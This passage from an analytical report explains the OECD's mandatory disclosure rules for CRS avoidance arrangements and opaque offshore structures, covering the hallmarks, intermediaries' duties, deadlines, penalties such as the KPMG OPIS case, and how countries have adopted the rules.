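Supervisors have published little about how many self-certifications are wrong. The Malta Tax and Customs Administration's *Circular on the findings and supervisory expectations* (2026) reports on a questionnaire that financial institutions answered in the first quarter of the year. The institutions were generally aware of their duties, but the administration wanted more consistent governance, more effective controls and better oversight of outsourced work. Poor oversight is particularly risky for self-certifications, because a bank is responsible for what its contractor knows even if the contractor never passes it on.

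The institutions were describing their own compliance, so the findings may be too favourable. The administration's announcement of the results also gives no error rate for self-certifications. But Malta appears to be paying more attention to the evidence behind these certifications. KPMG (2026) reports that institutions should keep enhanced review procedures and supporting documents for higher-risk cases, including customers with links to investment schemes. Deloitte's *MTCA sharpens expectations on CRS/FATCA governance and oversight* also notes a greater focus on how institutions prove they are carrying out their duties.

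Cyprus could publish more useful figures once banks finish reviewing existing customers in December 2026. The Tax Department could count the emails about corrected and new reports, then compare the corrections with the number of customers reviewed. The result would leave out evaders whom the banks failed to catch and include some innocent mistakes, but it would be based on individual customers' forms, which the studies of bank deposits could not examine.

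## Deciding whether an arrangement must be disclosed

Banks question customers one at a time, and an adviser who knows the questions can prepare clients for them. The OECD's *Model Mandatory Disclosure Rules for CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures* (2018) also put a duty on advisers to disclose two kinds of arrangement. CRS avoidance arrangements keep account data from a tax authority that should receive it, and opaque offshore structures hide the real owner of a foreign company or trust.

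An adviser who must disclose an arrangement has not necessarily broken the law. The rules give tax authorities information and do not change what banks report under the CRS, so they can apply to a legal arrangement. If the tax authority does not respond to a disclosure, the adviser cannot take this as approval.

### Design, marketing and effect

Rule 1.1 begins with a general test. An arrangement is a CRS avoidance arrangement if it is reasonable to conclude at least one of the following:

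- somebody designed it to circumvent the CRS
- somebody markets it as a way to circumvent the CRS
- it has the effect of circumventing the CRS

The word "arrangement" covers any agreement, scheme, plan or understanding, even one that no court would enforce. An arrangement circumvents the CRS if it avoids accurate reporting to a country where the customer is tax resident, in a way that undermines the standard's policy. This can happen even if the bank reports correctly to its own tax authority, for example because the bank's country has no agreement to exchange data with the customer's home country.

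The design and marketing tests also cover schemes that do not work. Suppose a promoter misreads the law and tells clients that accounts held through a certain kind of company are exempt from reporting. The banks report the accounts anyway, so tax authorities lose no data, but the promoter must still disclose the scheme. The disclosure could be useful, because clients who believed the promoter may have left the accounts off their tax returns.

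A lawyer who advises a client on whether an investment is reportable is not marketing an avoidance arrangement, but a fund manager who shows investors the lawyer's opinion to sell them the investment is marketing one. A financial adviser can also market somebody else's ordinary product as a way to avoid reporting, even if the issuer never intended that use.

The test is objective and depends on what a reasonable professional adviser would conclude if he fully understood the arrangement's terms and consequences and the circumstances in which people sell and use it. A promoter therefore cannot escape disclosure by saying that he meant no harm. Evidence of what an arrangement is "designed to" do has to come from the facts, such as a step with no apparent purpose except to stop a report, even though the phrase suggests a question about intentions.

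When the United Kingdom consulted on adopting the rules, some respondents argued that the intention to circumvent the CRS comes from the person who uses a scheme. The government disagreed in its summary of the responses, HMRC's *Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (2022). If somebody designed a scheme to avoid the CRS, the adviser must report it even if the client has a different reason for using it.

### The seven specific hallmarks

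After the general test, Rule 1.1 lists seven hallmarks. The OECD based them on the experience of tax authorities and on schemes that people had reported to its disclosure facility.

| Hallmark | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A product that works much like a financial account but falls outside the CRS definition | Keeping savings as electronic money instead of in a bank deposit |
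| (b) | Moving an account or its contents to an institution that does not report, or to a country that does not exchange data with every country where the customer is tax resident | Transferring savings to a bank in a country outside the CRS |
| (c) | Turning an account into one that is not reportable, or moving its contents into such an account | Splitting a balance to stay below a reporting threshold |
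| (d) | Turning a financial institution into one that does not report, or into one resident in a country that does not exchange data with every country where the customer is tax resident | Moving a family's investment company to a country that has no exchange agreement with the family's home country |
| (e) | Undermining a bank's checks on who the customer is or where she is tax resident, or exploiting weaknesses in them | Using a tax residence certificate to hide a second tax residence |
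| (f) | Making an entity count as active, investing through an entity without triggering a report, or preventing somebody from counting as a controlling person | Replacing a trust with a company so that the bank does not report the trust's beneficiaries |
| (g) | Classifying a payment to a customer, or for her benefit, as one that is not reportable | Having a trust pay a beneficiary's bills instead of paying her |

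The example of electronic money is becoming outdated. According to BDO's *Tax information exchange*, the OECD has extended the CRS to certain electronic money products, under rules expected to take effect from 2026. Where a country has adopted this change, providers report those products like other accounts. Hallmark (a) can still cover other products, such as derivative contracts that replicate the performance of shares without counting as a financial account.

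The word "every" in hallmark (b) matters for people with two tax residences. If the dentist is tax resident in Country A and Country C, a transfer to a country that exchanges data only with Country C can fit the hallmark, even though Country C's tax authority still receives a report.

An arrangement that matches a hallmark must still meet the general test to be disclosable, because Rule 1.1 repeats that test after the list. A woman who emigrates to a country outside the CRS and takes her savings with her matches the first part of hallmark (b), but she may not be circumventing anything. HMRC accepts that transfers to countries without CRS reporting need not be reported if they do not undermine the standard's policy. A company that counts as active because it runs a factory falls outside hallmark (f). That hallmark requires either some element designed to give the company active status or an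 investment structured so that a reasonable person would expect it to undermine the bank's checks.

### Tax residence certificates

The second part of hallmark (e) covers arrangements that stop a bank from identifying all the countries where a customer is tax resident. The OECD's commentary describes people much like X, who is tax resident in two countries and has a genuine certificate from the one that runs the scheme. If he gives his bank the certificate as proof of residence so that it will not find out about his tax residence in his home country, the arrangement fits the hallmark, because it hides a residence that the bank's checks should have identified.

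The certificate alone is not an avoidance arrangement. X could show it to the bank with a form that truthfully names both countries, and both tax authorities would then receive his data. There is also nothing to disclose if he has really moved and is tax resident only in the scheme country.

The OECD lists a scheme as high-risk because its tax and presence rules would make it useful to an evader, whereas the hallmark depends on how somebody sells or uses the residence or citizenship papers. An agent who sells Vanuatu citizenship as a way to travel more easily has therefore not marketed an avoidance arrangement, even though Vanuatu's schemes are on the OECD's list. An agent would be marketing one by recommending a Monaco residence certificate as a way to keep accounts secret, although Monaco is not on the list.

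The commentary discusses certificates in detail but doesn't mention bought passports. However, it applies hallmark (e) to arrangements that create documentary evidence to mislead a bank about where a customer is resident. A passport can mislead a bank in this way as well as a certificate can. If the rules didn't cover passports, they would miss the documents that seem to matter most, judging by Langenmayr and Zyska's deposit study.

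Where the 2023 amendments apply, an adviser can no longer cite a treaty tiebreaker to defend a form that leaves out the client's home country. This makes it easier to conclude that an arrangement using such a form circumvents the CRS.

Advice on taxpayer numbers raises a similar problem, because some people have several. HMRC says that advice to use one number instead of another is not normally reportable, but that it is if the choice of number is specifically part of what lets the client avoid a CRS report.

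### When missing data is not avoidance

Suppose the dentist withdraws USD 400,000 from her savings account in Country B and buys a flat there. The bank's next report shows a much smaller balance, and nobody reports the flat. She has not circumvented the CRS, because the OECD deliberately left real estate out of it. Under Rule 1.1, an arrangement does not have the effect of circumventing the CRS just because it reduces reporting, as long as the reduction does not undermine the standard's policy. Taylor Wessing's *The continuing march towards transparency* (2023) describes a similar example in HMRC's guidance, in which a UK resident uses money from a French bank account to buy property in France.

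The same reasoning applies to pensions. The CRS excludes certain pension products because they pose little risk and reporting them would be a burden, so a customer can normally move savings into one without anyone having to disclose it. But a promoter might use the exclusion for something very like a bank account, by selling a "pension" that accepts unlimited deposits and allows withdrawals at any time. The OECD treats marketing such a scheme as avoidance if it undermines the reason for the exclusion.

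Splitting a balance to stay below a threshold can also be avoidance. The commentary gives the example of dividing an account to remain under USD 250,000, but does not specify which accounts it means. The CRS applies a threshold of this size to accounts that entities already held when a country introduced the standard. Before that date, a company with USD 600,000 in one account could have put USD 200,000 in each of three banks, and none of them would have had to review its account.

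The dentist and the company both rely on limits that the OECD set, but it set them for different reasons. Real estate is outside the CRS because of the kind of asset it is, and the dentist really has exchanged her deposit for a flat. Small accounts are exempt because checking them would take a lot of work for little benefit. The company has split its balance but still has USD 600,000 in the bank, so this reason does not apply to it.

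The case is harder when a property developer advertises flats as a way to keep savings out of CRS reports. The commentary treats an arrangement as marketed for CRS avoidance if the seller uses the benefit of non-reporting to promote it, as this developer does. Rule 1.1 expressly protects harmless non-reporting only under the effect test. But the OECD's *Mandatory Disclosure Rules for Addressing CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures* (2023), a set of questions and answers, defines circumvention as something that undermines the policy of the CRS. On that definition, selling an ordinary flat is not circumvention, even if the advertisement suggests it is. The text supports either answer, so a cautious developer would change the advertisement.

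Transfers to the United States are also hard to judge. According to the commentary, moving an account there does not circumvent the CRS if the US passes the account information to the customer's country of tax residence under a Model 1A FATCA agreement.

The Tax Justice Network calls this exemption contradictory, because the US does not identify the people behind companies that hold accounts, while much of the rulebook is about hidden owners. The network is right about the gap in US data but may overstate how broad the exemption is, since it applies only if the US actually exchanges the account information. If a German puts money in a US account through a Panamanian company and Germany receives no information about it, his adviser cannot rely on the exemption.

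### Passive companies and trusts abroad

Now suppose the dentist buys the flat through a company in Country E. The registered shareholder is a local lawyer who holds the shares for her and keeps her name secret. The CRS does not cover flats, so no report is missing, but Country A has no way to find out that she owns the flat.

Rule 1.2 requires disclosure of a passive offshore company or trust that has a hidden owner and does not qualify for an exemption, even if it has no bank account. According to Simmons & Simmons' *OECD Model Mandatory Disclosure Rules for CRS avoidance arrangements* (2018), the OECD added this rule to reach structures that would not ordinarily be subject to CRS reporting, such as companies that hold real estate. Without it, a tax evader could move money from a reportable account into property, using a company to conceal their ownership, and an adviser might have nothing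 to disclose.

An entity is passive unless it runs a real business in the country where it is established or tax resident, with enough staff, equipment, assets and premises to do so. These resources must be connected to the entity's own activities. In an OECD example, a company in one country invoices a related company for services that a contractor supplies in another country. The company is passive because it has no staff or premises of its own. It would still be passive if it hired a receptionist and rented an office only to escape the definition.

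The test in Rule 1.2 is stricter than the one that banks apply under the CRS, which is based mainly on a company's investments. A company that only issues invoices for services might count as active under the CRS, and the bank would then not report its owner. The same company is passive under Rule 1.2, and an adviser may have to disclose it if the owner is hidden.

An entity is offshore if it is incorporated, resident, managed, controlled or established outside the country where its owners are tax resident. If even one owner is abroad, the entity is offshore for all of them. Otherwise, a tax planner could add a local owner to a foreign company and claim that it was domestic. A trust's "owners" are its controlling persons under the CRS, so an ordinary family trust can become offshore because one beneficiary lives in another country.

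Institutional investors are exempt, as are entities that they wholly own. They include:

- regulated banks, insurers, investment funds and pension funds
- entities whose shares trade regularly on an established market
- governments, central banks and international organisations

The OECD considers it unlikely that anybody would use bodies such as pension funds to hide a controlling owner. A company set up by two pension funds would therefore be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if a private investor also held even a small stake.

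### Five ways to hide an owner

The test for a hidden owner also looks at design, marketing and effect. It asks whether a structure prevents others from accurately identifying the real owner, or makes it look as if she is not the owner. Rule 1.2(d) lists five techniques:

- nominee shareholders who hold shares for somebody else without disclosing who it is
- control by somebody with no formal ownership, such as a person whose instructions a trustee habitually follows although the trust deed gives him no role
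- ways to use the assets or income without appearing as an owner, such as prepaid cards and interest-free loans
- companies from countries with inadequate rules on recording who owns and controls a company
- trusts from countries where trustees need not hold, or be able to obtain, adequate and current information about the people behind the trust

An option to buy can also give someone hidden control. In one of the OECD's examples, a person funds an unrelated company in return for the right to acquire nearly all its assets for a nominal sum. She isn't a shareholder, but she can take the assets by exercising the option.

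A company or trust in the structure matches the last two techniques only if it is itself not subject to the relevant duty. It is not enough that it comes from a country with weak rules.

When British advisers asked about owners who hide their identity for reasons unrelated to tax, HMRC answered that the reason does not matter if the structure obscures ownership, but that a structure is generally not reportable if the tax authorities can identify the owner. For example, if a singer buys her house through a company to keep the address out of the newspapers, the structure would usually not be reportable as long as the tax authorities can find out that she owns it. If the company also conceals her from the tax authorities, the structure is reportable even if she has a good reason for wanting privacy.

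### Four cases

A consultancy publishes a brochure for tax residence certificates from a country with no income tax. The consultancy promises that a client who shows the certificate to his bank can keep his account data from his home country. This is a CRS avoidance arrangement under hallmark (e) because the consultancy markets it as a way around reporting. The hallmark applies even though nobody has bought a certificate yet and a careful bank might detect the plan. If the brochure mentioned only the country's low taxes and pleasant climate, the decision would depend on the arrangement's design and effect. Instructions telling clients to leave their home country off the bank's form would then be strong evidence of avoidance.

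In the second case, a lawyer sets up a trust for a man's three children, who live abroad. When the trust opens a bank account, the deed names a charity as the only beneficiary. Two months later the trustees replace the charity with the children, as planned, and do not tell the bank. The OECD uses almost the same facts as an example of hallmark (e). A bank can normally identify a trust's beneficiaries from its deed, but this deed omitted the children when the bank read it, so the arrangement is disclosable. It would probably not be disclosable if the trust had genuinely supported the charity for ten years and the trustees had told the bank about the change at once.

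In the third case, a company in Country E owns a villa and has no staff or office. A local lawyer is its registered shareholder, but he holds the shares for a businesswoman in Country A, and no record available to the authorities names her. The company is passive, and it is offshore because she lives in another country. It is not an institutional investor, and the lawyer, as nominee, has not disclosed who he acts for. The structure must therefore be disclosed under Rule 1.2, even though no CRS report is missing. If the company also opened a bank account and the lawyer posed as its real owner, the structure could be a CRS avoidance arrangement as well.

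Finally, a couple in Country A set up a trust to invest money for their four grandchildren. Everybody involved lives in Country A except one granddaughter, who lives in Country C. Her residence makes the trust offshore, and it is passive because it only holds investments. But the deed names all four grandchildren, the trustees keep accurate records, and nobody else controls the trust. Since no owner is hidden, the arrangement does not have to be disclosed.

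The answer would change if the trustees routinely took orders from an uncle whom the deed did not mention. His control would make the structure opaque, and the granddaughter's residence abroad would bring it within Rule 1.2. If she and everyone else, including the uncle, were tax resident only in Country A, the structure would fall outside the rule because the trust would be domestic.

If she lived in Country A when the lawyer set up the trust, he does not have to disclose it merely because he later hears that she has emigrated. But if he does further work for the trust, he must take her move into account.

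### Whether the tests are too vague

Advisers object that they cannot always tell when an arrangement's effect makes it disclosable. The UK consultation received 20 written responses, mainly from professional bodies, accountancy firms and law firms. Respondents asked for practical examples and wanted the rules to exclude avoidance that neither the designer nor the user intended. PwC's *DAC6 Hallmark D requires a different approach* calls the EU's version of the test "a subjective standard".

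The OECD describes its test as objective, and the test does disregard what an adviser privately intended. But PwC also has a point, because two reasonable advisers could still disagree about whether an arrangement undermines the policy of the CRS. That policy is easy to identify for real estate, which the OECD expressly discusses, but harder to identify for a product that did not exist when the OECD wrote the standard.

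Official guidance has not removed the uncertainty. KPMG's *UK mandatory disclosure rules guidance is published* reports that HMRC's first guidance left it for later guidance to explain when trusts and widely held investments might obscure ownership. According to Taylor Wessing, HMRC's guidance says that an arrangement must "deliberately undermine" the CRS. But HMRC's earlier response to the consultation repeated the OECD's wording, under which an arrangement only needs to have the effect of circumventing the CRS. An adviser who relied on the word "deliberately" might fail to disclose an arrangement that has this effect by accident, even though the rule covers it.

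The OECD combined a general test with specific hallmarks so that the rules would cover known schemes without missing new ones. It also tried to make hallmarks (b) to (d) easy to apply. An investment manager can check them once, when the customer transfers money or converts an account, and can build that check into the firm's procedures. The Tax Justice Network criticised other aspects of the rules but defended their breadth because of the "infinite creativity" of the people who help clients abuse the law.

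The argument for a general test is strong, because a complete list of forbidden features would show promoters what to change. People can already adjust to fixed limits in this way. A company can divide its money into accounts of just under USD 250,000, and a customer can spend 89 days at home to avoid answering yes to a question about 90. A mistaken disclosure also does less damage than a mistaken tax bill, although it can send a client's name to a tax authority for no good reason.

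The specific hallmarks give advisers less certainty than the OECD suggests. Because the general test also applies to each of them, an investment manager whose software flags a transfer must still decide whether the transfer undermines the policy of the CRS. This is hardest when the effect on CRS reporting is accidental, because there is no sales brochure or suspicious step in the plan to help the manager decide.

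More worked examples would help with these cases, especially for trusts and new financial products. The OECD encouraged countries to discuss such guidance with advisers and offered to help coordinate it. Promoters could not avoid disclosure just by designing arrangements that differ from the examples, as long as the general test still applied to everything else.

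## Who must disclose, when, and what follows if they do not

Under the model rules, the duty to report an arrangement that meets the tests in Rule 1.1 or 1.2 falls mainly on intermediaries, who are either promoters or service providers. The client must report only what no intermediary has to report.

### Promoters and service providers

Under Rule 1.3, a promoter is anyone responsible for designing or marketing an arrangement. According to the OECD's commentary, people are responsible for the design if they add the features that get round the CRS or hide the owner, and they market the arrangement if they encourage others to enter it because of those features. The consultancy with the brochure on tax residence certificates is therefore a promoter, even if it copied the idea from a competitor.

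A service provider helps with or advises on the design, marketing, implementation or organisation of an arrangement. It might be the accountant who sets up the accounts or the firm that runs the offshore company from year to year. Unlike a promoter, a service provider has to disclose only if it could reasonably be expected to know that the arrangement is disclosable.

The duty to disclose does not depend on a person's profession. The OECD took much of the design of the CRS disclosure rules from its earlier work on tax avoidance, *Mandatory Disclosure Rules, Action 12* (2015), which covered only people involved in the tax aspects of a scheme. It dropped that limit for the CRS because investment advisers and lawyers who give no tax advice can still help a client avoid CRS reporting. If an employee does the work, the employer must disclose and pays any penalty.

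### What a service provider can be expected to know

Under the knowledge test, a service provider must take into account what he actually knows and any information readily available to him. For a bank, this includes the customer's file and whatever it collected for its anti-money-laundering and CRS checks. The provider also needs enough expertise to see what the facts mean, but only as much as his service ordinarily requires. For example, a clerk who files a company's annual return does not have to analyse the CRS like a tax lawyer.

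The test creates no new duty to investigate. *IEIM721060*, a page of HMRC's manual, gives the example of a lawyer who receives a large volume of documents but only needs to read the summary to do his job. He does not have to read the rest in case it mentions a reportable arrangement, but he cannot skip pages he would normally have read in order to stay ignorant.

A firm cannot avoid having to disclose by dividing the work so that nobody sees the whole plan. If two teams advise a client on the same transaction and share information, HMRC assesses their knowledge together. But if the client's director makes a passing remark to a junior employee in an unrelated department, HMRC does not assume that the two teams know about it.

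This spares honest firms from searching every email, but it also favours firms that know little about their clients. A firm whose normal checks are superficial may never learn enough to have a duty to disclose, provided that it meets its other legal obligations and did not design the checks to keep itself ignorant.

### Banks, certificate agents and other marginal cases

The table combines examples from the OECD's commentary with others from HMRC's *IEIM721040* and HMRC's *IEIM721050*.

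| Person | Usually outside the rules because | Has to disclose if |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that transfers money | It sees only one payment | It knows that the payment is part of an avoidance arrangement |
| Agent who obtains a tax residence certificate | The certificate has lawful uses | He could be expected to know that somebody marketed it to the client as a way to avoid reporting |
| Lawyer who files the papers for a transfer of foreign shares | The filing is a formality | Other information shows that the transfer is a step in a disclosable scheme |
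| Auditor who finds a scheme in a company's accounts | He gave no help or advice | He also advises on carrying it out |
| Firm that gives an opinion on whether a scheme is reportable | It did not help to set the scheme up | It also suggests a better way to structure the scheme |

The exemption for routine banking has limits. The OECD expects a bank to know whether the countries it regularly deals with have adopted the CRS, but not to know every country's exchange agreements at a given moment. A bank that opens an account for a foreign company may know that the company is offshore but not that it has no real business or that its shareholder is a nominee.

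An agent who only fills in X's application for a certificate and takes it to the tax office is in a similar position. If X's wealth planner tells the agent that the certificate will keep a Swiss account hidden from X's home country, the agent becomes a service provider. If the agent himself markets the certificate as a way to hide the account, he is a promoter.

HMRC also says that completing a client's tax return does not in itself make somebody an intermediary, because the work does not involve marketing or design. An accountant may still be an intermediary, however, because the definition on the same page also covers implementation and organisation, and the OECD's commentary includes people who do a scheme's administrative and compliance work if they know the scheme well enough to recognise what it is.

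### Where, when and what to file

Rule 2.1 requires an intermediary to file in a country if it is resident there, has its place of management there, or is incorporated or established under that country's laws. A foreign firm must also file there if it supplies the arrangement or service through a local branch, but only for what the branch handled. An agent in Vanuatu who sells passports online to Germans and has no other tie to Germany therefore does not have to file with the German tax authority, even if Germany has adopted the rules word for word.

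An intermediary has 30 days to disclose an arrangement, counted from the day a service provider supplies the service or a promoter makes the arrangement available. Making it available normally means settling its main features and explaining them to a client. But the OECD's commentary adds that not every feature has to be in place and that initial steps to market the arrangement are enough, so a cautious promoter would count from the first sales pitch.

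Under Rule 2.3, the report must contain:

- the name, address, countries of tax residence and taxpayer numbers of the person filing, his clients, the actual users or hidden owners, and the other intermediaries
- the date of birth of any client who is a potential user or a hidden owner
- a factual description of the features that get round the CRS or hide the owner
- every country where the intermediary has made the arrangement available

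A promoter only has to report information that he knows, possesses or controls. If he presents a scheme at a seminar, he does not have to name everyone in the audience, since they are not yet his clients. But he must name any listener who later tells him she wants to go ahead.

Several intermediaries may have to report the same scheme, and one firm may have ties to several countries. Rule 2.5 lets an intermediary leave out information if he has documents proving that the same tax authority already has it. If the seminar promoter has already described his scheme, he only has to add the new client's details.

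An intermediary can sometimes also rely on a report it has made abroad. For example, a report made in the country where it is resident can count in the country where it is merely incorporated, if the second country would require the same information. The country that receives the report must have similar disclosure rules and be able to exchange information with every country where the taxpayer is resident. Without the exchange condition, a promoter could file in a country that had no way to pass the report on.

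### Legal secrecy and the client's duty

Rule 2.4 exempts lawyers from disclosing confidential client information to the extent that national law makes it secret. The exemption covers only information that a country could also refuse to give another tax authority on request. A lawyer who relies on it must tell the client in writing, within the same 30 days, that the client has a duty to disclose.

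Suppose a wealth planner, a lawyer and their client all live in a country that has adopted the rules.

| Date | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The planner explains a finished avoidance scheme to the client | The planner files by 31 March |
| 20 May | The lawyer, who is bound by secrecy, advises the client on a company that the scheme needs | The lawyer tells the client in writing by 19 June that the duty to disclose is the client's |
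| 10 June | The client takes the first step and sets up the company | The client files by 10 July |

The planner's report has already named the client and described the scheme, so Rule 2.6 requires the client to add only what the lawyer withheld, such as details of the company. The client's report must also identify the other intermediaries, including the lawyer.

The client's filing deadline can pass before the lawyer has to tell him about the duty to file. If the client had taken the first step on 1 May, before he consulted the lawyer, he would have had to file by 31 May, but the lawyer could still have waited until 19 June to tell him.

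The client has the same duty if the intermediary has no link to the client's country. X would have to report his own arrangement if he got it from the agent in Vanuatu, unless he had written proof that the agent had reported it in a country with equivalent rules. The OECD says in its published answers that the duty prevents taxpayers from "insulating" themselves from the rules. But under the commentary, a taxpayer does not have to report where national law protects him from incriminating himself. If X has already given his bank a false form, he may be able to claim that protection.

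Legal secrecy also leaves the tax authority without warning, because the lawyer notifies only the client. If the planner in the example had also been abroad, nobody would have told the authority to expect a report.

The Tax Justice Network would limit secrecy to information a lawyer needs to defend a client in court proceedings. A lawyer who acts as a trustee, nominee shareholder or tax planner would have to disclose like anybody else. Where a country keeps absolute secrecy, the group wants the lawyer to at least report that he provided a scheme and how much money it kept out of CRS reports. If the client failed to come forward, the authority could make the lawyer name him. This would close the gap in the example, although some clients might stop asking lawyers whether their plans are legal.

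### Schemes that predate the rules

Rule 2.7 covers CRS avoidance arrangements that clients put in place on or after 29 October 2014 but before a country's disclosure rules took effect. By 29 October 2014, over 90 jurisdictions had committed to the CRS, but national laws did not begin to apply it until 2016 or later. People with foreign accounts therefore had more than a year to prepare.

Only promoters must disclose arrangements made before the rules took effect, and only those they actually know about. They have 180 days from the date the rules took effect to do so. They need not report an arrangement if they have documents showing that the account held less than USD 1 million immediately before it. This duty does not cover opaque structures unless they are also CRS avoidance arrangements.

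Y bought a house in 2016 so that his bank would treat him as a local resident, and that purchase falls within this period. If a promoter designed his plan in a country whose rules took effect on 1 January 2020, the promoter had until 29 June 2020 to report it, unless Y's account was below the limit.

The Tax Justice Network objected to both limits. It wanted the period to start in July 2014, when the OECD published the CRS, and it wanted smaller accounts included, because tax authorities could learn from any past scheme. The OECD set the USD 1 million floor because older arrangements are hard to trace. In 2023 it accepted that a country adopting the rules late might not be able to apply them back to 2014, for example because firms no longer had to keep records from that time. The United Kingdom's rules go back only to 25 June 2018. HMRC's *IEIM760000* says promoters will have to review their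 older arrangements on a "best efforts" basis.

### Penalties and the adviser's fee

The model rules leave penalties to each country, but the commentary suggests several:

- a fixed sum or, if greater, a percentage of the adviser's fees
- a fine for each day the report is late
- a ban on providing regulated or professional services
- publication of the names of advisers and taxpayers who do not comply
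- more time for the tax authority to assess tax connected with an undisclosed arrangement

The OECD recommends publishing names mainly where a person has admitted, or a court has found, that they intentionally used the arrangement to evade tax. Longer assessment periods put pressure on the client, who can otherwise hope that the authority will discover the arrangement too late to collect the tax.

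A memo from the accounting firm KPMG shows why a fine smaller than the fee does not work. In May 1998, a KPMG partner recommended not registering a tax shelter called OPIS with the US tax authority, the IRS. According to the copy on the website of the FRONTLINE television documentary *Tax Me If You Can*, he calculated that KPMG would earn USD 360,000 from the average deal and that the maximum penalty for not registering it was USD 31,000. The firm would therefore keep USD 329,000 per deal even if the IRS caught every one. He also argued that competitors did not register their shelters and that KPMG would lose business if it did.

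The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) found that KPMG had never registered any of its more than 500 products. The head of the firm's tax practice twice overruled a senior official who recommended registering a shelter. KPMG told the subcommittee that it had sold OPIS in 79 transactions for about USD 28 million in total, which puts the average fee per transaction close to the one in the memo.

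The penalty has to be larger still if the adviser might not be caught. Suppose disclosure would have cost KPMG the whole sale and the IRS had a one-in-four chance of finding an undisclosed deal.

| Penalty | Amount if caught | Average cost per deal | Fee left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum in the memo | USD 31,000 | USD 7,750 | USD 352,250 |
| Three quarters of the fee | USD 270,000 | USD 67,500 | USD 292,500 |
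| The whole fee | USD 360,000 | USD 90,000 | USD 270,000 |
| USD 1,000 a day for two years | USD 730,000 | USD 182,500 | USD 177,500 |
| Four times the fee | USD 1.44 million | USD 360,000 | Nothing |

The OECD wants penalties set as a percentage of fees to be high enough to remove any economic incentive to avoid disclosure. In this example, the percentage would have to be 400%. If disclosure only made a sale a quarter less likely, a penalty equal to the fee would be enough. HMRC's *IEIM750000* (2016), the index to the penalties section of its manual, provides for higher penalties where GBP 5,000 is "inappropriately low", and for daily penalties if a failure continues.

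KPMG's calculation left out the much larger risk of criminal charges. The firm later agreed to pay USD 456 million over OPIS and other shelters, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations*. The charges were for conspiring to defraud the IRS through illegal shelters, not for failing to register. A disclosure rule cannot rely on payments this large to deter non-disclosure when the scheme is legal.

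Penalties can be large, but a promoter in liquidation may have little money to pay them. HMRC issued a penalty of more than GBP 1 million to Hyrax Resourcing under Britain's older rules on tax avoidance schemes, according to Taxation's *Penalty for failure to notify under DOTAS* (2022). In *The Commissioners for HMRC v PNO Group Limited (in liquidation)* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal allowed HMRC's application for a penalty against a promoter that was already being wound up.

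A ban on practising is harder to escape if it applies to the adviser personally. The Tax Justice Network wanted the model rules to make bans, loss of licences and criminal sanctions compulsory. These penalties would probably work better against advisers with a large ordinary practice to lose than against those who sell only avoidance schemes and need no licence.

### Whether the rules depend on good faith

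The OECD's commentary concedes that a taxpayer who is trying to hide an arrangement is unlikely to disclose it. The Tax Justice Network criticises the rules more broadly as "far too dependent on good faith" from rogue advisers and their clients. For example, if X's agent is abroad and his bank suspects nothing, only X has a duty to report the arrangement.

The OECD replies that the rules mainly target advisers. In its published answers, it cites tax authorities' work on the Panama Papers, a leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, as evidence that such schemes typically involve several regulated service providers who are likely to comply. It also cites research suggesting that many rich people would rather use complex structures that formally follow the rules than openly fail to declare income. Such clients need professionals, who have more to lose than X does.

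One adviser who complies can be enough to expose a scheme, because he has to name every client and intermediary he knows of. If five people know enough about a scheme to have to disclose it, and each independently has a 20% chance of complying, the chance that at least one files is 67%. At 10% each, it is 41%. The real chance may be lower because promoters choose partners they trust. The knowledge test also excludes many of the banks and routine agents who would be most likely to comply.

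KPMG was a large, regulated firm and still did not register its tax shelters, so regulation alone does not make an adviser comply. But according to the memo, the IRS was barely enforcing the registration rule. The case is better evidence that disclosure rules fail when fines are low and enforcement is weak than that they cannot work at all.

The rules can also help when most advisers do not report. A promoter may have to file before finding any clients, so a tax authority can learn of a scheme from one report while there is still time to alert banks or change the law. Those who do not file risk a separate penalty, which the authority can seek without proving that a client evaded tax. The Tax Justice Network considers the rules useful because they make clear that nobody may get round the CRS by exploiting the letter of the law, which it expects to deter at least some people and large institutions.

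The group also proposed that every intermediary and taxpayer file a regular statement, even if only to confirm that they had no scheme to report. An adviser who hid a scheme would then have to sign a false statement instead of staying silent, which might frighten a respectable firm. But the requirement would create a lot of paperwork for honest people, and X has already shown that he is willing to sign a false form.

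The Tax Justice Network's proposal to protect and reward whistle-blowers addresses the good-faith problem more directly. An employee who prepared the papers for a scheme could report it even if the promoter, the lawyer and the client all kept quiet. According to the Network, the OECD did not mention such measures even as an option.

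## How countries adopted the disclosure rules and what they yielded

The OECD's model disclosure rules bind advisers only once a country writes them into its own law, which no country has to do. They are not a minimum standard, the OECD's term for a measure that participating countries must adopt and on which they review one another. The rules have spread much more slowly than the CRS, which countries adopted under that kind of pressure. By March 2018 the OECD counted 102 jurisdictions that had committed to begin CRS exchanges in 2017 or 2018.

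### Where the rules apply

All 27 EU countries must have a version of the rules under Directive 2018/822, known as DAC6, which requires advisers to report potentially aggressive cross-border tax arrangements. Category D of the directive covers CRS avoidance and hidden owners. The United Kingdom has adopted the OECD's own definitions. Its legislation is the International Tax Enforcement (Disclosable Arrangements) Regulations 2023 (SI 2023/38), according to HMRC's *Introduction to Mandatory Disclosure Rules (MDR)*. That makes 28 countries, compared with the 127 jurisdictions that exchange CRS data or have committed to do so.

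For other countries, the best clue is whether they have signed the OECD's agreement to exchange disclosures. According to the OECD's *28 jurisdictions sign international tax agreements to exchange information*, 15 jurisdictions signed it in November 2022. STEP, a professional body for advisers on trusts and estates, counted 16 in *Jurisdictions agree to exchange information on digital platforms and CRS avoidance* (2022). Orbitax's *Multilateral Exchange Agreements Signed on Income Earned on Digital Platforms* lists the participants in this agreement together with those in a second one, on digital platforms. Some countries signed only the second, so the list doesn't show who signed the disclosure agreement. Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and the United States are not on the list, which indicates that they signed neither.

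A country that has not signed the agreement may still have disclosure rules. Germany and France have not signed either, yet DAC6 binds both. Countries can also sign later, as Norway did on 26 November 2024, according to Orbitax's *Norway Signs Multilateral Agreement on Exchange of Information on CRS Avoidance Arrangements*. But DAC6 does not cover the five financial centres. If they have no rules of their own, a wealth planner whose only office is in one of them can sell a CRS avoidance scheme without reporting it to anyone.

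### The Cayman Islands

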